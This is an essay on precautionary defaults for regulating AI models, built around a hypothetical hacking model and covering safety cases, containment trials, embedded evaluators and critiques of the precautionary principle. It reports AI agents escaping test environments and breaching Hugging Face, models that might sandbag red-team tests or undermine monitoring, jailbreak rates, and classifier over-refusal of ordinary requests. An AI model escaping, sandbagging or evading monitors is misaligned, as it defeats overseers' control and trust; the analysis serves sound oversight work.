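A developer can also accept the presumption and argue that the model would still do no harm. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases of this kind for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform in tests, or undermine monitoring. In such a case, the developer has to prove that the safeguards would contain the model, rather than that the model is unable to do harm.

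OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a similar rule for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

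This kind of rebuttal requires different measurements. Suppose the regulator expects criminals to make 1,000 attempts a year to attack hospitals with Heron, and can accept one success. A containment argument assumes that every attempt would succeed unless a safeguard stopped it, so the safeguards have to stop 999 out of 1,000. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 independent trial attacks, all of them stopped. The testers also have to be as skilled and persistent as real criminals, and change their approach when it fails.

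The developer can run these trials even if its hacking test has run out of hard tasks, because the testers measure the safeguards, not Heron's ability. That advantage mostly disappears when the feared attacker is the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape from their test environments or reach the internet. If those models held back on purpose, the environments would look more secure than they are. A developer should therefore also use human experts and other models, and tell them how the defences work.

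Containment also depends on speed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in with its newer monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had studied that incident when it improved the monitoring, so an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test.

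In the September incident, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has since built a control system that can halt output within 35 seconds of a stop order. How much this helps depends on how long people take to give the order. If Heron could do 40 hours of human work in two hours, a response as slow as September's would come too late. The regulator should measure the total time from escape to shutdown and compare it with the time the model needs to do damage.

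### Safety cases and the hazards they leave out

A developer can present any of this evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In a safety case for Heron, the developer might claim that customers who use it through the developer's website cannot carry out the hospital attack. Narrower claims about filters, monitoring and shutdown times would support that claim, each with its own evidence. If a study of the filters turned out to be wrong, the regulator could see which conclusions depended on it.

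OpenAI's first guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, and not internal or external deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines call for technical safeguards, written dissents describing how a training run could go wrong, a way to pause the run and roll it back, and an account of the remaining risks. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist all have to approve.

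Seven weeks later, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before its release to customers. These requirements apply to every frontier model, so a developer has to make the case for a model's safety even when no test has given a bad result.

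The main objection to safety cases is that they can cover only the hazards someone has thought of. thezvi worries about this pattern of listing risks, and doubts that completing OpenAI's whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Suppose a safety case shows that each of ten hazards has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 1 in 1,000. If there is a 5 percent chance that the list omits a hazard, and an omitted hazard would cause a catastrophe one time in ten, that adds a risk of 1 in 200. This is five times the risk from the listed hazards, and more work on those hazards would not reduce it.

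Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not yet systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. Containment helps somewhat, since a model without network access cannot cause harm that requires a network, even if nobody foresaw it. But this works only while the isolation holds, and OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it should not rely on isolation alone.

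The objection is strongest against a claim that a system is safe in general. A precautionary default concerns a particular harm, so a rebuttal only has to address that harm. The regulator can lift the presumption about hospital attacks without declaring Heron safe in every respect, and can impose a new one if someone finds evidence of another danger. Before accepting the developer's case, the regulator should also have outsiders try to add to the developer's list, because they may notice something its staff missed.

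### Who judges the rebuttal

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The people who decide whether a safety case is good enough therefore answer to the organisation that wants to release the model.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies have since made agreements, but on very different terms:

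| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six researchers with employee-level access, and no company veto over publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, who may speak freely only to approved staff |
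| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | Freedom to set priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the METR team has company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. But the team has only six people, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with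 the documents. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with the process.

Anthropic's choice of evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

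The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November give assessors far less than employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

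Access to staff matters because a developer's documents may not record its employees' concerns. Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three of them for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of the three told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

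The assessments could still be useful. One claim Apollo will examine is that monitors could detect a model's reasoning if it tried to subvert its developer. Containment arguments depend on this kind of claim. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Their role is to report, so OpenAI still decides when a restriction ends. An independent certifier could make that decision instead, using their reports as evidence.

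A certifier would also need measurements it can check. OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold.

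### Expiry dates, reviews and open-ended presumptions

An expiry date ends the presumption on a fixed day unless the regulator renews it. This protects developers from officials who never decide, but reaching the deadline doesn't make the model safer. A developer might even do better to wait than to test, since a test could confirm that the model is dangerous.

A condition based on evidence avoids this problem. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, delayed the initial training of its new frontier models for a fixed six weeks, according to InfoCom. OpenAI's condition gave it a reason to produce evidence, but nobody could have said in advance how long the hold would last.

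An open-ended presumption is reasonable when it does little harm. In December 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a high risk. The company could keep that assumption indefinitely because it could still sell the models with safeguards. A regulator that withholds a model altogether needs to reconsider much sooner, because customers get none of the model's benefits while the presumption lasts.

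For burdensome restrictions, a scheduled review is usually better than automatic expiry. The presumption stays in force until the evidence is good enough, but the regulator has to make a new decision and publish its reasons by a set date. That date should depend on how long the missing test takes. If the test is an eight-month trial, the regulator will probably have no new evidence to review after six months, while a review after twelve leaves four months to study the results. Since the developer will probably have newer models by then, the regulator should ask for evidence that carries over to them, such as a validated test that evaluators can quickly repeat on the next model.

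Some changes should prompt a review before the scheduled date. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or connecting the model to new software increases the risk. The same kinds of changes can make a rebuttal outdated. Evidence that Heron is safe as a chatbot would not cover a version with internet access, so the presumption should return if the developer adds that access without new evidence.

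For Heron, the terms might read:

*The presumption ends when the certifier accepts evidence that Heron cannot carry out a 40-hour network intrusion, or that its safeguards stop at least 999 in 1,000 attempts. The certifier decides within 60 days of receiving a complete file and publishes its reasons. Every six months it reports what evidence is missing and how long that evidence would take to obtain. If two reports in a row show no progress, ministers decide publicly whether to keep the restrictions.*

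If the certifier misses the 60-day deadline, the developer should be able to get a court order requiring a decision. Automatic release would be too dangerous, because an official's delay is not evidence that Heron is safe. Ministers would decide about dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. They may have good reason to keep Heron off the market for years, but they would have to say so and defend the choice to voters.

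## How the default becomes too cautious

If ministers keep Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, off the market for years, some hospitals will suffer attacks that it could have helped them prevent. Critics of precaution think regulators routinely overlook such losses. Cass Sunstein goes further and argues that a regulator who does count them can get no guidance from a strong precautionary principle.

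### Risks on both sides

Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, calls the precautionary principle incoherent and potentially paralysing because every course of action carries risks. He had made this case against the strong form of the principle in an earlier article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), objecting that it "leads in no direction at all" rather than that it leads in bad directions.

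The precautionary default is open to the same objection. No test can rule out that withholding Heron will leave a hospital vulnerable to an attack. A regulator that applied the default evenly would therefore have to treat withholding as dangerous too, and the default would forbid the measure it requires. It would also forbid a restricted release, since some criminals might get through the restrictions and some defenders might be shut out.

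Suppose criminals with access to Heron would carry out ten extra attacks on hospitals a year, while hospitals with access would prevent twelve. Withholding the model would then result in two more attacks a year than releasing it. If the developer limited Heron to vetted security staff, hospitals might prevent nine attacks and criminals might carry out only one. Limited access is the best of the three options, but the regulator finds it by comparing the attacks prevented with the attacks caused. A rule based only on the danger of release would not require that comparison.

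Sunstein also thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people see some of the risks and miss others. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they pay more attention to what a new product might damage than to what it might improve. They judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind, and neglect how unlikely a frightening outcome is. Many believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mostly from human intervention. People also overlook the wider effects of regulation.

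Some of this fits AI well. The break-in at Hugging Face made headlines, but nobody writes about a hospital network that stayed vulnerable because its staff could not use a better tool. The belief that nature is benign matters less here, although a regulator might make a similar mistake by assuming that the world is safe without the new model.

However, explaining why people like a rule does not show that the rule is wrong, and two options can both carry risks without the risks being equal. A reviewer of *Laws of Fear* in America magazine mentions scientists who agree that tobacco and alcohol are major killers but see no reason to ignore more than 60,000 American deaths a year from industrial toxins. Sunstein's objection succeeds against a regulator that refuses to compare risks, but it does not establish what the comparison would show.

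### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, claims to prove that no version of the principle can reasonably be applied to decisions that may have fatal outcomes. The argument does not need numerical probabilities, only judgements such as "more likely". Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions behind the more powerful of Peterson's two theorems. In plain words, they are:

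- *Precaution.* If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, prefer the act that is sufficiently less likely to do so, unless the danger is negligible.
- *Trade-offs.* If a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.
- *Dominance.* Do not prefer one act to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
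- *Order.* Any two acts can be ranked, and the rankings never run in a circle.

Peterson proves that nobody can satisfy all four. He considers the last three reasonable and therefore rejects the first. Two hypothetical release plans show roughly where the trouble arises:

| | Large benefit | Small benefit | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 60 percent | 30 percent | 10 percent |
| Plan B | 40 percent | 55 percent | 5 percent |

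Plan B gives up some of the chance of a large benefit and halves the chance of catastrophe, from 10% to 5%. According to the trade-off condition, some reduction in the danger exactly compensates for the lost benefit. Suppose that reduction is 5 percentage points, so the regulator is indifferent between the plans. If 5 points also counts as "sufficiently less likely", the precaution condition requires the regulator to prefer plan B, which contradicts its indifference.

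Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic but not the conditions. He points out that Peterson himself describes the idea behind the principle as avoiding some outcomes even when the potential benefit of risking them is enormous. Someone who believes this has already rejected the trade-off condition, so it is no surprise that the principle conflicts with it. Boyer-Kassem is right about that, but a regulator that rejected all trade-offs would have to give up any benefit, however large, for any noticeable reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Harsanyi's example of the job seeker who is afraid to fly was meant to show how unreasonable that is.

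A second objection is that Peterson's precaution condition compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a team that can repair a leaking nuclear plant by either of two methods. To put numbers on his example, suppose method Y kills the team in one situation, which has a probability of 15 percent, while method X kills them in five other situations, each with a probability of about 9 percent. Method X is three times as dangerous overall, at 45 percent. Peterson's condition still favours X because 9 percent is lower than 15 percent, a result no supporter of precaution would accept.

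Boyer-Kassem adds that the theorem assumes the decision-maker can list every possible outcome. Other writers consider the principle most useful when nobody can list them all. Their examples include the damage done to the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

Peterson and Boyer-Kassem have not settled their dispute. Peterson defended the theorem in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem repeated his objections to it in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

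For AI regulation, how the regulator uses the default matters more than who is right. If the regulator treats catastrophe as a harm no benefit can outweigh, either Peterson's theorem applies or the regulator must accept the consequences of refusing every trade-off. But the regulator can instead use the default only to decide what to assume about a model's abilities. It can presume that Heron can attack a hospital and still weigh the benefits and harms of each response, including with the break-even formula. Peterson's view allows this, since he thinks the principle may guide what people believe, though it cannot determine what they should do.

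### Precautions that pass their own test

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel tries to defend the principle as a guide to action. He takes Sunstein's objection seriously and rejects some of the easier answers to it, such as requiring a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies. This requirement rules out far-fetched dangers, but the principle still contradicts itself whenever evidence that the precaution itself does harm also meets the minimum. That would happen if hospitals could show convincingly that they needed Heron.

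Another answer is to apply the principle only to the danger at hand. Doctors who give a patient antibiotics before an operation are guarding against infection, and on this view resistant bacteria are a separate matter. Steel replies that a doctor has no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious side effect. An AI regulator that considered only misuse would make the same mistake.

Steel's own answer is *proportionality*, which he divides into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means that a regulator should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

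His main example is climate policy. He argues that climate change could be catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent of world output by 2050, which he considers expensive but not catastrophic. A rule against risking catastrophe therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it.

Suppose the rule for Heron is to restrict any action for which there is scientific evidence that it could lead to attacks on many hospitals. The rule applies to releasing the model without restrictions. If security experts can show that many hospitals rely on such models to repair their networks, the rule also applies to withholding the model, so it cannot justify doing that. It may still justify giving access to vetted defenders, as long as nobody has comparable evidence that this would leave many hospitals exposed. If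 the rule allows two forms of restricted access, the regulator should choose the one that burdens users less.

This answers the charge that a strong principle must contradict itself, but the answer depends heavily on where the regulator sets the threshold for catastrophe. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes Steel for not making clear what counts as catastrophic, or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. Suppose the regulator sets the threshold at 1,000 deaths. Withholding a medical model then passes the consistency test if it would lead to 900 deaths and fails if it would lead to 1,100. A developer and a regulator could agree on every fact and still disagree about the result, though Steel's requirement at least makes clear exactly what they disagree about.

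The same review raises a problem that is probably more common in practice. Steel wants precaution to influence how scientists interpret evidence, which rule regulators choose and how governments tell them to make decisions. The reviewer thinks this would count the same harm two or three times. With AI, worst-case assumptions could also stack across institutions, because the evaluators, the certifier and the lawmakers might each add caution without allowing for what the others had added. The evaluators should therefore report their best estimate and its uncertainty, and leave the caution to whoever makes the decision.

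### Sunstein's rule for catastrophes

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for three reasons that precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophic outcomes are possible. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians may delay without good reason when they would have to pay for a precaution now but the benefits would come much later. And in some situations the probabilities are unknown.

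The first reason seems to conflict with his earlier account, in which people pay too much attention to frightening outcomes, but both can be true of different dangers, or of the same danger at different times. People may ignore AI-assisted biological weapons for years because they have never seen an attack, then demand excessive restrictions the week after one. A regulator that decides on its precautions in advance is less likely to make either error.

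Sunstein's own objection also mostly doesn't apply to the narrower principle, because nearly every policy carries some risk but few carry a risk of catastrophe. Filtering a model's answers about viruses might slow some research, but that would lead to millions of deaths only through an unusual chain of events. The objection does apply if the regulator withholds a model that could help stop a pandemic, because then both options could end in catastrophe. In that situation Sunstein and Steel would both have the regulator consider the harm on each side, and a milder measure is likely to do better than a ban.

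### What Japan's nuclear shutdown cost

In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) measured actual harms from precaution, whereas its critics often rely on hypothetical ones. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's other reactors shut down one after another, mostly for routine inspections. For several years, the authorities in effect presumed that the reactors were dangerous, keeping nearly all of them closed until their operators could show that they met stricter safety requirements.

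Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity became more expensive. Prices rose most in regions where power companies had relied heavily on nuclear energy, by as much as 38 percent. The researchers used these regional differences to estimate how much less electricity people used as prices rose, then examined how the higher prices changed the number of deaths at different temperatures. More people died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

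The 2019 working-paper version of *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014, and compared this with an earlier count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. The data covered only Japan's 21 largest cities, which have about 28 percent of the population. If the effect was the same everywhere, the national total would be about 4,600, or more than 1,100 deaths a year.

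The comparison with the evacuation does not show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the evacuation had already taken place when the reactors closed. Deaths from the shutdown should be compared with those that further accidents would have caused if the reactors had stayed open. To prevent more deaths than it caused, the shutdown would have had to avert nearly one accident as deadly as Fukushima every year. For an accident ten times as deadly, the chance would have had to be about 9 percent a year. Fukushima was the only accident of its kind in Japan's roughly 45 years of commercial nuclear power, so by this measure the shutdown appears to have caused more deaths than it prevented. The calculation leaves out contaminated land and lost homes, which would favour the shutdown, and air pollution from the extra fossil fuel, which would count against it.

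The study also has the usual limits of research on a natural disaster, since the earthquake and tsunami disrupted much more than the electricity supply. The government also asked people to save power. If these appeals were strongest in the regions that had lost the most nuclear capacity, they may have caused some of the deaths that the study attributes to prices. The shutdown would still have contributed to those deaths, because it was one reason for the appeals. The government could have kept the reactors closed and helped poor or elderly people with their heating bills, which might have prevented many of the deaths.

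Two lessons carry over to AI. First, the victims of a precaution can be very hard to identify. In Japan, for example, no death certificate listed the price of electricity as the cause. Second, people who lose one source of something they need will turn to another, which may have its own dangers. A security engineer who cannot use a well-guarded model may download one without safeguards.

The number of deaths in Japan can't be used to estimate the harm from delaying a new AI model, because Japan withdrew a large part of an energy supply that people already depended on to stay warm. When a developer delays a new model, its customers keep the older one and go without the improvement. The Japanese case is closer to a regulator ordering a model off the market after hospitals or power companies have built it into their work. A regulator should assess the harm from that kind of order separately,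 and give users time to switch if the danger allows it.

### Legitimate work that safeguards block

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These included classifiers that block detailed help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had tested such classifiers on an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But the model also used 23.7 percent more computing power and refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary requests, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

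Even with an average of 0.38 percent, a few users could have a serious problem. Suppose 1 percent of requests come from biologists and chemists, and all the additional refusals fall on them. They would then lose 38 percent of their requests, while everyone else would lose none. The true distribution is probably less extreme, but a regulator should ask for refusal rates by profession. It should also ask again later, because the rates can fall. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer generation of classifiers refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic made all these measurements itself, so they are not independent.

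The harm to security work is harder to establish. A criminal and a defender may both ask a model to turn a known flaw into a working attack, the criminal to break in and the defender to check whether a repair has worked. OpenAI's warning that its checks on Astra would interrupt some legitimate work is good evidence of this harm, but a regulator cannot tell from it how many defenders lose time or how much.

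Even an accurate classifier may block mostly legitimate users. Suppose 1 in 1,000 security requests is malicious, and a classifier stops 95 percent of those and 2 percent of the legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 95 malicious ones and 1,998 legitimate ones, so about 95 percent of the requests it blocks are legitimate. This might be acceptable if each malicious request could shut down a hospital and each legitimate user lost only ten minutes, but not if the legitimate users were trying to stop an attack in progress. A developer could have outside security experts examine a sample of blocked requests to find out which case is closer to the truth. Programmes for vetted defenders reduce the harm from blocking legitimate users, though a small hospital may find it harder to get approval than a large security firm.

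Most claims about delayed benefits have little evidence behind them so far. OpenAI's delay of Astra, for example, does not show what people would have achieved with the model in that time. Researchers have been better able to measure the effects of delay for medicines, because they can compare countries that approved the same drug in different years. Sunstein includes pharmaceutical regulation among his examples, since strict approval protects patients from bad drugs but makes them wait for good ones. AI products have sometimes reached Europe months after the United States, so researchers could attempt a similar comparison. Until they do, a developer's estimate of lives lost to delay deserves the same scrutiny as a regulator's estimate of lives at risk.

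Critics also say that a duty to prove safety favours large companies. A $20 million trial takes 0.1 percent of the annual revenue of a company with $20 billion, but 20 percent of the revenue of one with $100 million. Companies may also exploit precaution deliberately. Sunstein accuses European farmers of invoking it to stifle American competitors, who are much more likely to grow genetically modified crops. That is a reason to be suspicious when a leading AI company asks for rules its rivals would struggle to meet, but it does not prove that the rules are unnecessary.

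It is unclear how many small AI developers such rules would drive out, and the number depends on how lawmakers write the rules. The revenue limit in California's SB 53 protects most small companies, but a small company's model may be as dangerous as a large one's. Where the danger is severe, public funding for shared tests would be a better remedy than a revenue limit.

### Letting people experiment first

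Some critics want to reverse the default. In the mid-2000s, the philosopher Max More proposed a *proactionary principle*, on the grounds that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable to humanity. Under this principle, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict a technology, and they have to count the opportunities that people would lose. More still accepts restrictions that are proportionate to how likely and how serious a harm is.

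The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trial and error. If regulators allow only trials that they know in advance will cause no errors, people lose what they would have learned from the errors. They also remain poorer, with fewer resources for dealing with dangers nobody foresaw.

Recent AI incidents give this argument some support. OpenAI, for example, improved its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. Regulating after harm also lets lawmakers respond to real dangers instead of guessing at ones that may never appear. This approach is better for a model that sometimes gives bad tax advice, because customers notice the mistakes and can complain or sue, and the developer can correct the model within days.

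The approach works only if people notice the harm soon, trace it to its cause, and can stop it before it becomes intolerable. An epidemic that someone started with a model's help might meet none of these conditions. Investigators might never find out that the attacker had used a model, and cutting off access to the model would not stop the virus.

The history of chlorofluorocarbons shows that waiting for visible damage can do harm, because the damage may continue for decades after governments act. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone, but scientists did not report the hole over Antarctica until 1985. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, and the ozone layer will need until about the middle of this century to recover.

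More and Wildavsky are therefore most convincing about harms that are small and easy to trace. Their argument weakens as a single error becomes larger and harder to undo. It also supports limited release, a precaution they might accept because it lets users learn from mistakes while few people are at risk.

### Signs of overcaution

A reviewer of a regulator's decision can look for four signs that the default has become too cautious. None proves it, but each should lead to a question that the regulator has to answer.

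Excessive caution is easiest to spot when a decision leaves out the benefits. The file on Heron might contain 80 pages about attacks on hospitals and nothing about the hospitals that want to use Heron. The regulator should identify who loses from the restriction and estimate, at least roughly, how much.

Another sign of too much caution is a worst case without a mechanism. The reviewer can ask the regulator to write down each step from the model to the harm, with the evidence for it. If a step is missing, as it was between Heron and a national blackout, the presumption should not cover that harm. Missing evidence for a step is less serious, since the default exists for cases in which some step is unproven.

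The reviewer should also ask which milder measures the regulator considered and why it rejected them. Under Steel's efficiency requirement, a ban is hard to defend if limited access would provide nearly the same protection. Europe's governments had milder alternatives during their moratorium on genetically modified crops. A regulator may have good reason to reject every milder measure, for example if the developer plans to publish a model's weights, but it should record that reason in the file.

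Finally, the reviewer can apply the standard of proof to products that people already use. Suppose the regulator demands proof that no user could ever learn anything from Heron that would help in an attack. A search engine, a university library and a textbook on network security would all fail. The regulator then has to say how much danger Heron adds beyond these sources, and set the standard for that added danger. Existing products are an imperfect guide, because some may also be too dangerous and a new model may do far more damage than a textbook. But if no product anywhere could meet the standard, no amount of testing would help the developer, and the standard is in effect a ban.

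## How the default becomes empty

A precautionary default can also be *empty*, meaning that someone invokes it and no decision changes. Suppose a company announces that it will treat its new model as dangerous because it cannot rule out that the model helps with hacking. It then releases the model on the planned date, to the planned customers, with filters it had already built for other reasons.

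An empty default can mislead people, even if it seems harmless next to one that keeps a useful model out of hospitals. Legislators may put off a law because companies appear to have restrained themselves, and researchers may join a company because of a promise that turns out not to bind it.

### Too weak to matter or too strong to follow

In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) argue that the principle is vague and ambiguous in all its forms, and that nobody can make it precise without making it implausible. *Precautions & nature* describes a continuum from weak versions that no reasonable person could oppose to strong versions that would force governments to rethink regulation completely. A regulator therefore seems to have to choose between a weak version that changes nothing, because everyone already accepts it, and a strong version that would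 change so much that people ignore it once it becomes expensive.

A vague precautionary rule can require almost nothing. The Wingspread statement, which Turner and Hartzell examine, does not specify which precautionary measures to take, so a developer could comply by adding a warning to its terms of use.

The dilemma is less serious for a narrow rule than for a general principle. The extra tenfold margin for pesticides is precise, and American regulators apply it unless a maker produces reliable data. It is also plausible, because Congress limited it to one kind of product and one group of people. A general principle has to cover everything from a mild rash to an epidemic, so any precise version of it will be absurd in some cases. A default for one danger from AI models doesn't have to cover that range, so it can be both precise and plausible.

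Weak versions can also matter more than the dilemma suggests, because a rule that everyone accepts can still change a decision when it applies to someone who would profit from ignoring it. Nearly everyone agrees in the abstract that governments need not wait for complete proof. Pfizer still challenged an antibiotic ban in court, partly because nobody had conclusively shown the harm, and lost.

### Anthropic's promise

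Anthropic made one of the most explicit promises of this kind in version 2.2 of its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The company sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all its models then operated under the baseline, ASL-2. A model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

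To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to argue that it was far enough below this threshold. The company had to map the most likely ways people could misuse the model and run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. Its researchers also had to try to get dangerous help from a version of the model without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

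Anthropic promised that if it could not make this case, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold." It would then apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model did not need ASL-4. If the safeguards were not ready, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

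Anthropic foresaw, in a footnote, a substantial period in which it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule out the danger. The policy was therefore a real precautionary default for systems that could not be verified.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two weaknesses. First, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had made its case. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but did not need approval from either. Second, the company reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading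 the US government to act.

### What changed for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used the default in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tests related to weapons. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them without having determined that they were necessary.

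The main safeguards against misuse were the classifiers, which at first blocked only help with biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards and paid researchers who found *universal jailbreaks*, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up, because its experts thought a weapon maker would need help over many steps.

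Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Two people had to authorise access to them, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

It is less clear that the default changed anything when Anthropic invoked it. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not determined that they were necessary, so it had a response ready by the time its staff could not rule out the danger.

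But the default may have had its effect earlier. A speed camera can make a driver slow down even if she never gets a fine. Anthropic knew that its policy would block a more capable model without the safeguards, so it had a reason to build them in advance.

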